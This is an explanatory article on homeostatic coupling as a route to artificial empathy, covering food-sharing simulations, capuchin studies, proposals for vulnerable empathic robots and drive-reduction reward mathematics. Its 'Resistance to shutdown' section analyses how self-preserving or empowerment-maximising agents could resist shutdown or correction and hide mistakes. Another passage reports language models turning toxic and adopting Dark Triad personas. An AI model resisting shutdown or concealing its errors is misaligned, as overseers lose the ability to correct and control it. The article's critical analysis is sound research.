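# Homeostatic coupling between agents as a mechanism for artificial empathy

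## What homeostatic coupling is

Homeostatic coupling makes one artificial agent's internal need depend partly on another's. Researchers study it as a possible mechanism for artificial empathy. If a partner's hunger disturbs an agent's own internal state, an agent that acts only to correct its own disturbances may end up feeding the partner. The idea draws on physiology, where bodies survive by keeping their internal conditions within limits, and on research on animal behaviour, where some biologists attribute helping to distress that spreads from one animal to another.

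The smallest working example, from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), has two simulated agents and a supply of food. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food. The other, the Partner, can take no actions and depends on the Possessor for every meal. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every time step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, and it stays low until that agent gets food. At each step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes food to the Partner, which sets the Partner's energy to high. If either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy, the run ends and a new one begins.

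If the Possessor has only its own energy to look after, it does best by eating at every step, and the Partner starves next to a full food supply. Passing food has a small drawback for the Possessor, because its own energy may fall to low on any step when it does not eat. The Partner cannot repay a meal, punish a refusal or even beg, so the Possessor needs some other reason to pass. This problem also has a practical side, since in 2023 Christov-Moore, Man and colleagues proposed artificial empathy as a way to prevent antisocial robots.

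### Need, reward and learning

Homeostasis is how a living thing keeps internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the range it needs to function. A simulated agent has no metabolism, so the programmer gives it a variable that stands for energy, a rule that lowers it over time, and a rule that raises it when the agent eats. The current values of such variables make up the agent's *internal state*. The *set point* is the value the programmer has built the agent to maintain. *Drive* here means only the distance between the internal state and the set point, and it is zero when the agent has no need.

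An *agent*, in this literature, is a program that receives observations and selects actions. Its *policy* is the rule that links observations to actions, usually as a set of probabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a number, the *reward*, after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase reward over the long run. An *episode* is one run of the simulation, from a starting state to a reset. The Possessor's episodes end when either agent goes hungry for too long, so the length of an episode also measures how well the pair is doing.

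In most reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the rewards in advance, such as one point per food pellet. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is instead the reduction in drive (a later section gives the formula). The same meal therefore gives a starving agent a large reward and a full agent little or none.

Yoshida and Man also require vulnerability, by which they mean a loop between an agent's condition and its ability to maintain it. The worse off the agent is, the harder recovery becomes. In one of their environments, an agent whose energy falls too low can no longer move, so only a partner can fetch the food that would restore it.

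An ordinary homeostatic agent's drive depends only on its own energy. A coupled agent's drive also rises when its partner's does. The *coupling weight*, written *w*, sets how much the partner's drive counts relative to the agent's own. The partner's drive has no effect when *w* is zero and counts half as much as the agent's own when *w* is one half. The agent still acts only to reduce its own drive, but the Possessor can now have a high drive even with a full stomach, and passing food becomes one way to lower it.

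### What psychologists mean by empathy

Psychologists have not settled on a definition of empathy. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, repeat an older remark that there may be almost as many definitions as people working on the subject. Much of the field nevertheless distinguishes affective from cognitive empathy, and *To empathize with a group or an individual?* defines the two in a form close to the one the simulations use. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feelings, while cognitive empathy is identifying and understanding them from an objective stance. Newen and colleagues show that understanding does not require sharing with the example of an anaesthetist, who can see that a patient is afraid of the needle, and can calm the patient, without also being afraid.

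*Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* defines empathic concern as a partly emotional motivation to improve another individual's welfare. This concern doesn't require feeling the same emotion as the other individual. Newen and colleagues imagine Anne, who thinks Peter has no good reason to be angry about how someone treated him. Anne isn't angry, but she can still feel sorry for Peter.

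Conversely, an individual can catch another's distress without feeling concern for the other, which psychologists call *personal distress*. *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (de Waal, 2008) gives an example from rhesus monkeys. When an adult punishes an infant and the infant keeps screaming, other infants rush over and embrace it, mount it or pile on top of it. De Waal interprets this as the other infants being upset and trying to calm themselves, although it can look like comforting.

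The simulations keep a thin slice of all this. Yoshida and Man compare four versions of the Possessor:

- With no empathy, the Possessor receives only its own energy level and has only its own drive.
- With *cognitive empathy*, the Partner's energy level arrives as an extra observation, and the Possessor's drive stays as it was.
- With *affective empathy*, the Partner's drive adds to the Possessor's, but the Possessor does not observe the Partner's energy.
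- With *full empathy*, the Possessor has both the observation and the coupling.

So cognitive empathy means only that an agent observes its partner's state, and affective empathy means only that the partner's state disturbs it. The cognitive version doesn't include understanding why the Partner is hungry or how things look from the Partner's side. (De Waal uses the same term for a richer capacity, in which an animal is affected by another's emotion and also assesses its cause.) In people and animals, distress spreads because one individual sees or hears another, but in the basic simulation of affective empathy, the program adds the Partner's need directly to the Possessor's drive. The Partner's hunger therefore disturbs the Possessor even though the Possessor can't observe the Partner's energy level, only its own.

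None of the four includes concern for the Partner's welfare as a separate element. A coupled agent acts to reduce its own drive, so its state most closely resembles what psychologists call personal distress. This resemblance matters because people can deal with personal distress without helping anyone. De Waal gives the example of people covering their eyes at a gruesome film.

### Coupling without feeling

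A thermostat could measure the temperature in its own flat and in the one next door, and turn on a shared boiler when the two flats' combined shortfall from their target temperatures is large enough. A cold flat next door would then help trigger the heating, but nobody would conclude that the thermostat feels sorry for the neighbour.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilds the food-sharing case in a small hand-written controller in which a reader can inspect every update. Sanyal calls the point at issue "a claim about control architecture" and expressly denies that the work bears on empathy, altruism, consciousness or moral status. Once information about a partner's need has reached an agent, it may remain one more available fact, or it may alter the variables that the agent regulates, which is coupling. An engineer can build either design, or cut the connection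 in a finished agent and watch what happens to its behaviour.

People have long been tempted to describe simple machines as if they had minds. Sanyal recalls Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, imaginary machines with a few sensors and motors whose movements invite this kind of description. Yoshida and Man are less guarded than Sanyal, and their abstract ends with agents that "empathize, or feel as they feel". Nothing in their experiments depends on whether the agents feel anything. An agent with a coupled drive might or might not have feelings, and the fact that it passes food would be poor evidence either way.

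Researchers who work with animals face a milder form of the problem. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* reviews experiments in which rats and mice react to each other's distress. It attributes emotional contagion to the animals but leaves open whether they have conscious feelings or any awareness that the distress belongs to someone else. The review also counts any action that benefits another individual as prosocial, whatever the motive. Similarly, saying that a simulated agent "helps" means only that the Partner ends up better off.

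### The monkeys behind the test case

The Possessor and the Partner are modeled on real animals. De Waal (1997), in *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins*, put pairs of adult capuchin monkeys in a test chamber with a mesh between them. One monkey received cucumber for twenty minutes, then the other received apple. The monkey without food could reach an arm through the mesh but could not get to the bowl. De Waal and Berger (2000) point out that the monkey with food could have kept all of it by staying away from the mesh. Many did not, and some of their food passed to the other monkey.

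The food transfers were less like the simulation than the phrase "food sharing" suggests. *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys* (de Waal, 2000), a follow-up, reports the count from the earlier study. Across 9,896 food interactions, active giving, in which a monkey walks up to the mesh and pushes food to the other, made up 0.3% of transfers. In nearly all the rest, the partner reached through and collected pieces that the possessor was holding or had dropped. The possessor usually ate most of the food. De Waal came to prefer the term "facilitated taking", since the possessor brings food within reach and then puts up with the loss.

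The follow-up also found signs of reluctance, as possessors left fewer whole pieces of apple near the mesh when a partner was in the other compartment than when it was empty. The monkeys could also gain from tolerance, because the roles switched after twenty minutes. De Waal tested sixteen pairs of females six times each, and when the first possessor had allowed more taking than usual, the second tended to allow more in return. He suspects that a friendly mood carries over from the first half of the test to the second, without the monkeys keeping an exact count, and he calls this attitudinal reciprocity.

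The simulated Possessor can therefore be generous only through an act that real capuchins hardly ever perform. It gives up the whole meal for that step, and the Partner can never return the favour. This is a crude model of capuchins, but it has an advantage as a test of coupling because reciprocity cannot explain any passing that occurs.

Hattori, Leimgruber and colleagues (2012), in *Food-related tolerance in capuchin monkeys*, tested whether capuchins respond to a partner's need. A monkey spent ten minutes beside a partner that was either eating apple or sitting in front of apple it could not reach. In half the tests an opaque panel hid the partner. The first monkey then received food. The partner took food about twice per test on average if the first monkey had watched it eat, about five times if it had eaten out of sight, and about six times if it had not eaten. The difference thus depended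 on what the first monkey had seen, though the sample was only twelve pairings. Hattori and colleagues prefer the explanation that the first monkey recognised that its partner had less need, but they could not exclude a change in the first monkey's own motivation, such as a more competitive mood. In a simulation, the observation and the change in motivation are separate lines of code, whereas an experimenter cannot give a monkey the knowledge that its partner has eaten without the other effects of seeing it eat.

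### Contagion as a source of help

De Waal's review of empathy gives a reason to expect coupling to motivate helping. Biologists explain altruism by its eventual benefits, either the survival of relatives or a returned favour. But these benefits often come so late that the animal is unlikely to connect them with its help, and a benefit it cannot foresee cannot motivate it. Something more immediate must, and de Waal proposes emotional contagion, the tendency to take on another's emotional state, which gives the helper a stake in how the other fares. He compares empathy to a Russian doll, with contagion at the core and concern and perspective-taking as outer layers that depend on it. He argues that understanding without that core would be "cold" and as likely to serve a torturer as a helper.

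The best animal evidence de Waal cites for contagion dates from 1964, when two teams found that rhesus monkeys would refuse to pull a chain that delivered food if it also gave a companion an electric shock. The monkeys went without food, so the companion's pain clearly affected them, but it is much less clear how. De Waal allows that they may only have been avoiding an unpleasant state of their own.

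His review also reports that bystander chimpanzees often console the loser of a fight, but that researchers who looked for the same behaviour in monkeys found almost none, and that macaque mothers did not comfort even their own young after a fight. If monkeys catch each other's distress, as the chain experiments suggest, then catching distress is not enough to produce every kind of care. Newen and colleagues think the doll model needs improvement or at least expansion, and propose comparing species along five separate dimensions. Coupling experiments test a narrower claim than either account makes, that a link between two agents' needs can produce help in an agent with none of the doll's outer layers.

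### Questions about the mechanism

The first question is whether coupling leads an agent to help its partner, and whether observation without coupling fails to. The basic simulations make helping easier by giving the agent its partner's true energy level, whereas an animal or robot has to infer another's state from outward signs. Yoshida and Man propose a *self-decoder*, a network that trains on the agent's own states and expressions and then reads the partner's state from the partner's expression. The next question is whether an agent can learn to help this way. It also matters what happens when a partner displays hunger it doesn't have, or when the agent finds a way to reduce its shared drive that leaves the partner as hungry as before.

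Food may also be scarce. The *metabolic load* is how fast agents lose energy relative to what food restores. Under a heavy load, one meal may not be enough to sustain two agents, however strongly their needs are linked. An agent coupled to ten partners instead of one may never come to rest, because somebody is nearly always hungry. Over many generations, an agent that gives food away can also do worse than one that keeps it. Evolutionary biologists would ask about *relatedness*, or *r*, which is how much more likely than average the recipient is to share the giver's genes. Among de Waal's capuchins, a DNA analysis identified only one of 36 pairs of adult groupmates as probable relatives, so kinship is unlikely to account for most of the food shared through the mesh. Whether a coupled agent could compete successfully with uncoupled ones, with or without relatives nearby, is a harder question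 than whether it will share food.

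## The 2023 proposal for preventing antisocial robots

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued that an AI system with the power to harm people should be vulnerable itself, and should register harm to others as harm to itself. The essay appeared in *Science Robotics* in July 2023, about a year and a half before the first food-sharing simulations. Kingson Man, who later built those simulations with Naoto Yoshida, was one of the essay's ten authors. Much of the proposal grows out of a view held by another author, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, that feelings are the mind's expression of how well the body is doing.

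### The argument, step by step

Most work on artificial empathy teaches a machine to recognise feelings and respond suitably. A care robot might classify a grimace as pain and say something kind. In their abstract, Christov-Moore and colleagues object that such methods overlook affect and so "promote sociopathic behaviors". They are comparing these machines to people who recognise others' feelings accurately but are unmoved by them.

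In Crable's January 2026 account of the group's work, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, last-named author Jonas Kaplan argues that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also be able to do harmful things nobody anticipated. Crable's example is a program that schedules surgery and starts to favour patients with better-paying insurance over sicker ones. A designer who foresaw this could write a rule against it, but would also have to foresee every other case.

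A machine that incurred a penalty whenever somebody got hurt would not need such a list. Damasio says in the same account that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Such a machine would have a reason to avoid harm even in situations its designers did not foresee, provided it could detect the harm.

A machine cannot be harmed if nothing can go badly for it. Damasio told Cooperman, in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, that artificial minds have no life to worry about and "have nothing to lose." So the designer must first give the machine something to lose, and then connect it to what people could lose.

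The diagnosis and the remedy come from the 2023 abstract, while the points about unforeseen cases and about harm "to itself" come from the 2026 interviews. The abstract also makes the very strong claim that vulnerable and fully empathic AI is *necessary* to prevent sociopathic robots. The steps above give a reason to think that a built-in penalty would help in cases the rules don't cover, but they don't rule out other ways of making a machine safe.

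### Feeling machines

The vulnerability half of the proposal appeared earlier, in Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They object that the usual definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals, leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself, as living things do through homeostasis. Such a machine would have a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour, both working somewhat as feelings do in animals.

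In a passage quoted by Nerdist, Man and Damasio said they wanted to start, "paradoxically", by making robots easier to damage, whereas engineers usually try to make them tougher. One of their examples is a soft electronic skin containing droplets of liquid metal. When the skin tears, the droplets rupture and change the surface's conductivity, so the robot can register where it has been damaged. They suggested that a homeostatic robot might behave better by acting as if it had feelings, even if it never had inner experience in the human sense.

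They also considered the worry that a clever robot with a will to survive might turn on people. According to a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they thought it would not, provided that it "would be able to know about the feelings of others". They proposed two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy.

That condition requires *knowing about* another's feelings, which is cognitive empathy. In 2023 Man and Damasio co-wrote an essay arguing that cognitive empathy on its own would make machines sociopathic. They still saw the danger they had identified in 2019, but their safeguard had changed from knowing about other people's states to being affected by them.

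### Three stages of construction

The 2023 essay proposes that a machine first learn to maintain itself. The machine then learns to predict the states of others and to correct those predictions when they are wrong. Finally, it maps the others' states onto its own, so that their condition affects the variables it regulates.

Suppose an engineer followed this plan for a robot that lifts patients out of bed. In the first stage, the robot would keep its battery charge, motor temperature and joint strain within safe limits. In the second, it would predict how a patient will react to a particular grip and revise the prediction if the patient flinched unexpectedly. In the third, the patient's predicted pain would raise the robot's drive, much as strain in its joints does.

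Only the last stage is homeostatic coupling. A robot that completed only the first two would look after itself and predict people well, but would not be affected by what happens to them. That is fairly close to the machine the essay is meant to prevent, so a project that stalled before the last stage could leave its builders worse off than not starting.

The idea of mapping others onto oneself comes from neuroscience. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Damasio and Marco Iacoboni from the 2023 essay, describes brain regions that are active both when a person acts and when they watch someone else do something similar. Researchers have found comparable shared circuits for emotional empathy and touch. People have similar bodies, but a lifting robot has nothing that corresponds to a patient's sore hip, so someone has to decide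 which of the robot's variables the patient's pain should disturb, and by how much.

Kadambi and colleagues want to extend the programme from robots to language models that also process images and video. They propose variables for energy, thermal stress and arousal that would change over time and alter the model's rewards. They also suggest a test in which one agent's internal state affects another's, to see whether the agents share resources. They acknowledge that nobody had yet applied internal embodiment, in the biological sense, to such models.

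### Care without a coupling term

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, October 2025) shares several authors with the essay but makes a more ambitious argument. It suggests that an agent could come to care for others without a designer linking their needs to its own, if it were mortal, part of the world it acts on, and able to plan far enough ahead.

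The proposal uses two phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger and gives them technical meanings. *Being-in-the-world* means that the agent's sensors, motors and even its policy are parts of the environment, so events can damage or alter them. *Being-towards-death* means that the agent will drift into a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. In a terminal state, nothing the agent does affects what happens next. Ordinary simulations restart the agent after a failure, but an agent that is mortal in this sense is not restarted.

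Since the agent cannot foresee every threat, its best protection is to keep many options open. The measure of this is *empowerment*, which one of the authors, Daniel Polani, helped to define in 2005. In its standard form it is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that results, and $I$ is the information that the one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. A robot with four actions that reliably lead to four different rooms has an empowerment of two bits, because its choice settles which of four outcomes occurs. If the doors are locked and every action leaves it where it was, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero in any terminal state, so an agent that maximises empowerment over a long period will try to stay alive.

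Other agents matter because they can widen or narrow those options. A colleague who can fetch a spare part adds options, so an agent that wants to keep them has a reason to keep the colleague in working order. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues also doubt that an embodied agent can draw a firm line between itself and the rest of the world, since it has imperfect control even over its own body. It may come to treat others who are predictable and well coordinated with it as extensions of itself. The researchers describe this as a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

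The 2023 essay argues that designers should build the coupling in, while the 2025 paper argues that care can emerge from interdependence. These claims need different evidence. The case of the Possessor and its helpless Partner shows how they differ. If the run did not end when the Partner starved, the Partner's death would not reduce the Possessor's options. A Possessor that cared only about its own options would then have no reason to pass food, but a coupled one still would.

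Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues call Yoshida and Man's 2024 paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, the evidence most directly relevant to care. In that study, agents helped only when the program coupled their drives. This is good evidence for building the coupling in, but it gives little support to the idea that care emerges by itself, since the uncoupled agents could starve too and still didn't help. Yoshida and Man concluded that prosocial behaviour needs some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis. Their experiment doesn't refute the 2025 argument, however, because their agents reduced drive and did not maximise empowerment.

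A simulation of an agent and its pet looks more promising. The agent maximises the variety of its future actions and states, and it gives up some of its own freedom so that the pet can move about more. The experimenters did not program it to look after the pet, but they made the pet's movements count by including the pet's states in the agent's representation. If the agent is maximising variety across everything represented, a pet that moves about more raises the total directly.

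This emergent care may also not reach the people who most need help, because an agent that extends itself to reliable partners has the least reason to extend itself to them. The 2025 paper opens with eldercare and disaster response as settings where machines will need to be trustworthy. But a confused patient who cannot get out of bed is unpredictable, coordinates poorly with the robot, and gives it few new possibilities for future action.

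Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues concede that when one agent's gain is another's loss, an agent may gain options in the short term by restricting others. They think this usually backfires in an open-ended world, but leave the comparison of competitive and cooperative settings to future work. They also list a separate route to care, in which agents share stress by coupling their own equilibrium to the distress of others. Their main argument does not use this coupling, but it remains available as a backup, and present evidence supports it better than the main route.

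### Whether an unfeeling machine is like a sociopath

Many people outside this group also compare AI to sociopaths, but they disagree about what to do. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) quotes Lo and Ross's remark that a language model is "inherently sociopathic" relative to a typical human, and treats real empathy as something machines will never have. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, interviewed on PRISM's *Exploring Machine Consciousness*, also thinks developers are building sociopathic machines, but he proposes giving them models of themselves and of other minds. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that making machines better at modelling other minds would not address the central problem.

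A human sociopath is an awkward model for a machine with nothing to lose, because sociopaths get hungry, feel pain and will die. Crable notes that they at least fear for themselves, which an AI does not. They already have the vulnerability that the 2023 essay wants to give machines, but they lack the link to other people. Living in societies where everyone depends on others has not reliably made them care, which is also a problem for the 2025 argument. If engineers gave a machine self-preservation but failed to give it empathy, it would resemble a sociopath much more than a present-day chatbot does.

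Recent evidence of bad behaviour in language models doesn't settle the matter either. Roshni Lulla, one of Kaplan's doctoral students, told Crable that a few wrong answers to trivia questions can be enough to make ChatGPT toxic. One model, after being told that Paris is the capital of Germany, made racist remarks and talked about killing humans. But by Crable's account the model had no feelings before or after the wrong answers, so a lack of feeling cannot explain why its behaviour changed.

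Lulla also prompts models to adopt the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The models do so easily and often go further than prompted, while strongly prosocial prompts make them only neutral. This difference is worth explaining. Kaplan hopes such work will give early signs that a model needs attention. The results show how readily a model takes on a character, but they don't show that it has that character by nature.

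The analogy captures de Waal's point that understanding others can be useful to a torturer as well as a helper. This applies to any machine that has no reason to avoid harm, and the designer could supply that reason in more than one way.

### Whether the machine must be vulnerable

In principle, a designer could build a robot whose only drive is to reduce its patient's discomfort. Such a robot would have no needs of its own to weigh against the patient's. Under the 2023 proposal, however, a robot with a low battery and a patient in pain has to weigh recharging against relieving the pain.

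Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer in two ways. First, the robot's own regulated states might serve as a template for understanding other people's, as the third stage of their pathway requires. This is a claim about what learning requires, and experiments could test it by training agents with and without needs of their own. Second, a robot that never maintained itself would soon be useless. This is sound, but the robot would need only ordinary upkeep, such as returning to a charger, and most of that does not require self-preservation as an overriding goal.

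Some writers would prefer a machine without human-style empathy. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an argument, drawing on the psychologist Paul Bloom, that simulated empathy could avoid the bias and selectiveness of human empathy and would not tire. A coupled agent might well be selective too, since it responds only to those whose states someone has connected to its own.

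In Crable's description of the group's current plan, an AI would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health". Undesired actions would upset their balance, and good actions would restore it. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea, though Crable suggests that such machines may be some way off. If the system works this way, its designers must decide beforehand which actions are undesired, so they still need the list that Kaplan says they cannot complete. Coupling avoids the list only if the AI's variables are disturbed by the condition of the person affected, whatever action caused it.

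Making robots vulnerable might also raise a moral problem. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about having a low battery. If nothing does, the robot's vulnerability is a control variable and harms nobody. If future machines do feel bad, their builders will have created suffering in order to make them considerate. *Artificial consciousness*, a review that discusses Man and Damasio's proposal, reports a call to suspend research into conscious machines until 2050 because such machines might suffer.

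### Resistance to shutdown

Some researchers found it reassuring that AI lacks any wish to survive. Inverse reported that Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, told an audience in New York that machines without a self-preservation instinct would not mind being switched off. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Man and Damasio's proposal to give machines a goal of self-preservation appeared within weeks of Zador's article. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns had been reassured by the lack of a survival instinct and thought that adding one would allow the dangers this lack had prevented.

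The lack of a survival instinct may offer less protection than LeCun supposed. Man and Damasio cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper "The basic AI drives", which argues that a system with almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Survival in such a system is a means to another goal, whereas Man and Damasio would make survival the overarching goal.

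Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an agent that wants to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a system powerful enough to reshape the world without having any stake in it may be more dangerous. They add that vulnerable agents may be more open to *corrigibility* (accepting correction from people) because they share some of our priorities.

The first half of this reply compares two dangers without reducing either, and it leaves out machines that have a stake in human welfare but none in their own survival. The second half is a hope, and the paper's own definitions count against it. To the agent, being switched off looks just like a terminal state, since its empowerment falls to zero. A promise to switch it back on would not obviously help, because the paper defines a state as terminal if the agent cannot get out of it by its own efforts,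 even when outsiders could restore it. An agent that maximises long-run empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid the off switch unless its designers made a specific exception, which the paper does not provide.

The older, purely homeostatic design is less worrying here. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostatic goals are safer because they are bounded, so once a variable reaches its set point, more is no better. A robot with a charged battery and cool joints has little left to pursue. Empowerment has no such limit, since an agent can nearly always use another option. Because the 2025 paper moves from set points to maximisation, it loses one of the best safety arguments for the approach it builds on.

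Crable's account also includes a warning that threatening an AI with shutdown if it misbehaves could simply teach it to avoid detection, and that somebody might not reach the switch in time with a large robot or a self-driving car. A machine with something to lose would have a stronger motive to hide its mistakes. Kadambi and colleagues suggest benchmarks in which a model must rest or seek food even when this conflicts with its assigned task. Training models to score well on such a test would reward them for putting their own upkeep ahead of instructions.

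Coupling can give a robot another reason to resist shutdown. If an operator switches off a care robot while its patient is still in pain, the robot can no longer relieve a need that counts as partly its own. Even a robot with no interest in its own survival could therefore have a motive to stay on, and that motive would grow with the weight its designers gave to the patient.

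## How bodily need becomes reward

The way a homeostatic agent's internal state turns into reward determines whether it would starve itself, overeat or accept its own death. Older theories of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal needs food, but not how it learns to get it. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) explained this learning by combining homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin took the idea that reward is a reduction in drive from the psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, and put it in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

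### What a meal earns

The internal state at time $t$ is a list of numbers, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, with one entry for each regulated variable, such as energy, water or temperature. The set point $H^*$ is a list of the same length, and the drive $D_t$ is a distance between the two. After each step the agent receives

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. A step towards the set point earns a positive reward, and a step away earns a negative one.

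Suppose that energy is the only variable, its set point is 0, and the drive is the square of the energy level. Each meal adds 0.1 to energy, and $\beta$ is 100. (Yoshida and Man use these values in one of their environments.) The same meal then earns very different rewards:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 |
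| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −7 |

Eating brings no net reward when the agent's deficit is half a meal, because the meal leaves it as far above the set point as it was below. In Yoshida and Man's environment, energy also falls by 0.003 at every step. In each step without food, an agent at −0.5 therefore loses about 0.3 points of reward, while an overfed agent at 0.3 gains about 0.18.

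Digestion may take hours to change an animal's internal state, which is too late for the animal to connect the change with what it did to get the food. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that the brain estimates a meal's effect from its taste and smell, and immediately calculates the reward from that estimate. This fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. It would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. An animal with a biased estimate will keep seeking foods that do little to meet its needs.

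### Why going hungry first does not pay

A starving agent gets more reward per meal, but it can't increase its total reward by skipping food, because it loses as much while getting hungry as the meal later returns. If its energy falls from −0.4 to −0.5, the agent loses 9 points, and the meal that restores it to −0.4 earns 9.

Reinforcement learning also gives later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward by a *discount factor*, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses 9 points now and recovers 8.91 a step later, for a net loss of 0.09. An agent that starts at −0.5, eats, and then returns to −0.5 gains 0.09 points, because it was less hungry for one step. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals offered both sequences will choose the one that begins with relief.

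The same arithmetic covers a whole lifetime. Leaving out $\beta$, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}).$$

Every drive after the first appears in two neighbouring rewards. $D_1$ enters the first reward with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, where $\gamma$ shrinks it, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. In the same way $D_2$ leaves $-\gamma(1-\gamma)D_2$, and so on. As long as the drive stays within some limit, the total is

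$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D_0$, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives, which means getting close to the set point quickly and staying there. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) arrives at the same reward as part of a method for a wider class of problems, in which an agent's score depends on a running total.

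If $\gamma$ equals 1, the second term disappears, and the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. A policy that nearly kills the agent would then score as well as one that keeps it near its set point, provided both start and finish in the same states. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount the future. Their argument holds for a learner with this reward, but a learner that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would have a reason to stay near the set point even without discounting.

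An agent that maximises the discounted total will sometimes raise its drive on purpose, which a controller that reacts only to measured deviations would never do. Suppose a cue warns an animal that its temperature is about to drop by two degrees. If it waits, the squared deviation will be 4. If it first shivers until it is one degree too warm, the cold takes it to one degree below normal, and the squared deviations add up to only 2. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best response is to warm up by about half the expected drop.

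In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced both effects in 500 simulated agents that could choose whether to warm up when the cue appeared.

### What happens when an episode ends

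The derivation above assumes that the agent goes on for ever, but simulated agents usually don't. Keramati and Gutkin's own proof covers only paths that finish at the set point, where the final drive is zero. If an episode ends after $T$ steps at some other drive, $D_T$, and the algorithm counts no reward after that, then $D_T$ appears only once, with a minus sign, and no later step gives any of it back. The total becomes

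$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\gamma^t D_{t+1} - \gamma^{T-1}D_T.$$

The last term equals what the agent would lose by staying at the final drive $D_T$ forever, since $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^{T-1}+\gamma^{T}+\dots)=\gamma^{T-1}$. Ending an episode therefore has the same effect on the agent's total reward as keeping its drive at that value forever.

With one need, this usually works as a designer would want. If an episode ends when energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, the agent dies at a drive of about 1, the highest the drive can go, so death is the worst available outcome.

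This reward has no separate penalty for dying. If an agent falls off a cliff just after a perfect meal, its drive stays at zero from then on, which is the best possible score. Starving can also score better than surviving. Suppose there are two needs, the drive is the sum of their squares, and the episode ends when either need falls past −1. An agent that can find only enough food and water to hold both needs at −0.8 lives with a drive of 1.28. If it drank its fill and died of hunger, its drive would stay at about 1, which is a better score. A designer who wants the agent to survive needs to penalise death directly, or make sure that every fatal state has a higher drive than any state the agent might have to live in.

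The obvious alternative, a penalty equal to the agent's drive at every step, handles death worse. The penalties stop when the episode ends, so death counts the same as staying at the set point with every need met. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared the reward definitions from earlier studies and found that the difference between successive drives performed best. This may be partly because of how the difference treats death, and perhaps also because it gives the agent immediate credit for progress. The second effect is much like *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards for progress to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

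With the drive-reduction reward, the end of an episode has the finality that Christov-Moore and colleagues want a mortal agent to face, because no later action can change the total reward. How bad that end is still depends entirely on the agent's drive at that moment.

### Choosing the drive function

Squared error is only one way to measure the distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin use a family of functions,

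$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},$$

and the choice of $m$ and $n$ affects behaviour. Squared error has $n=2$ and $m=1$. Ordinary straight-line distance has $n=m=2$, and if energy is the only need, a meal that does not overshoot is then worth the same to a starving agent as to a slightly hungry one. Squared error makes hunger matter, but it treats the needs separately, so food is worth as much to a thirsty agent as to one that has just drunk.

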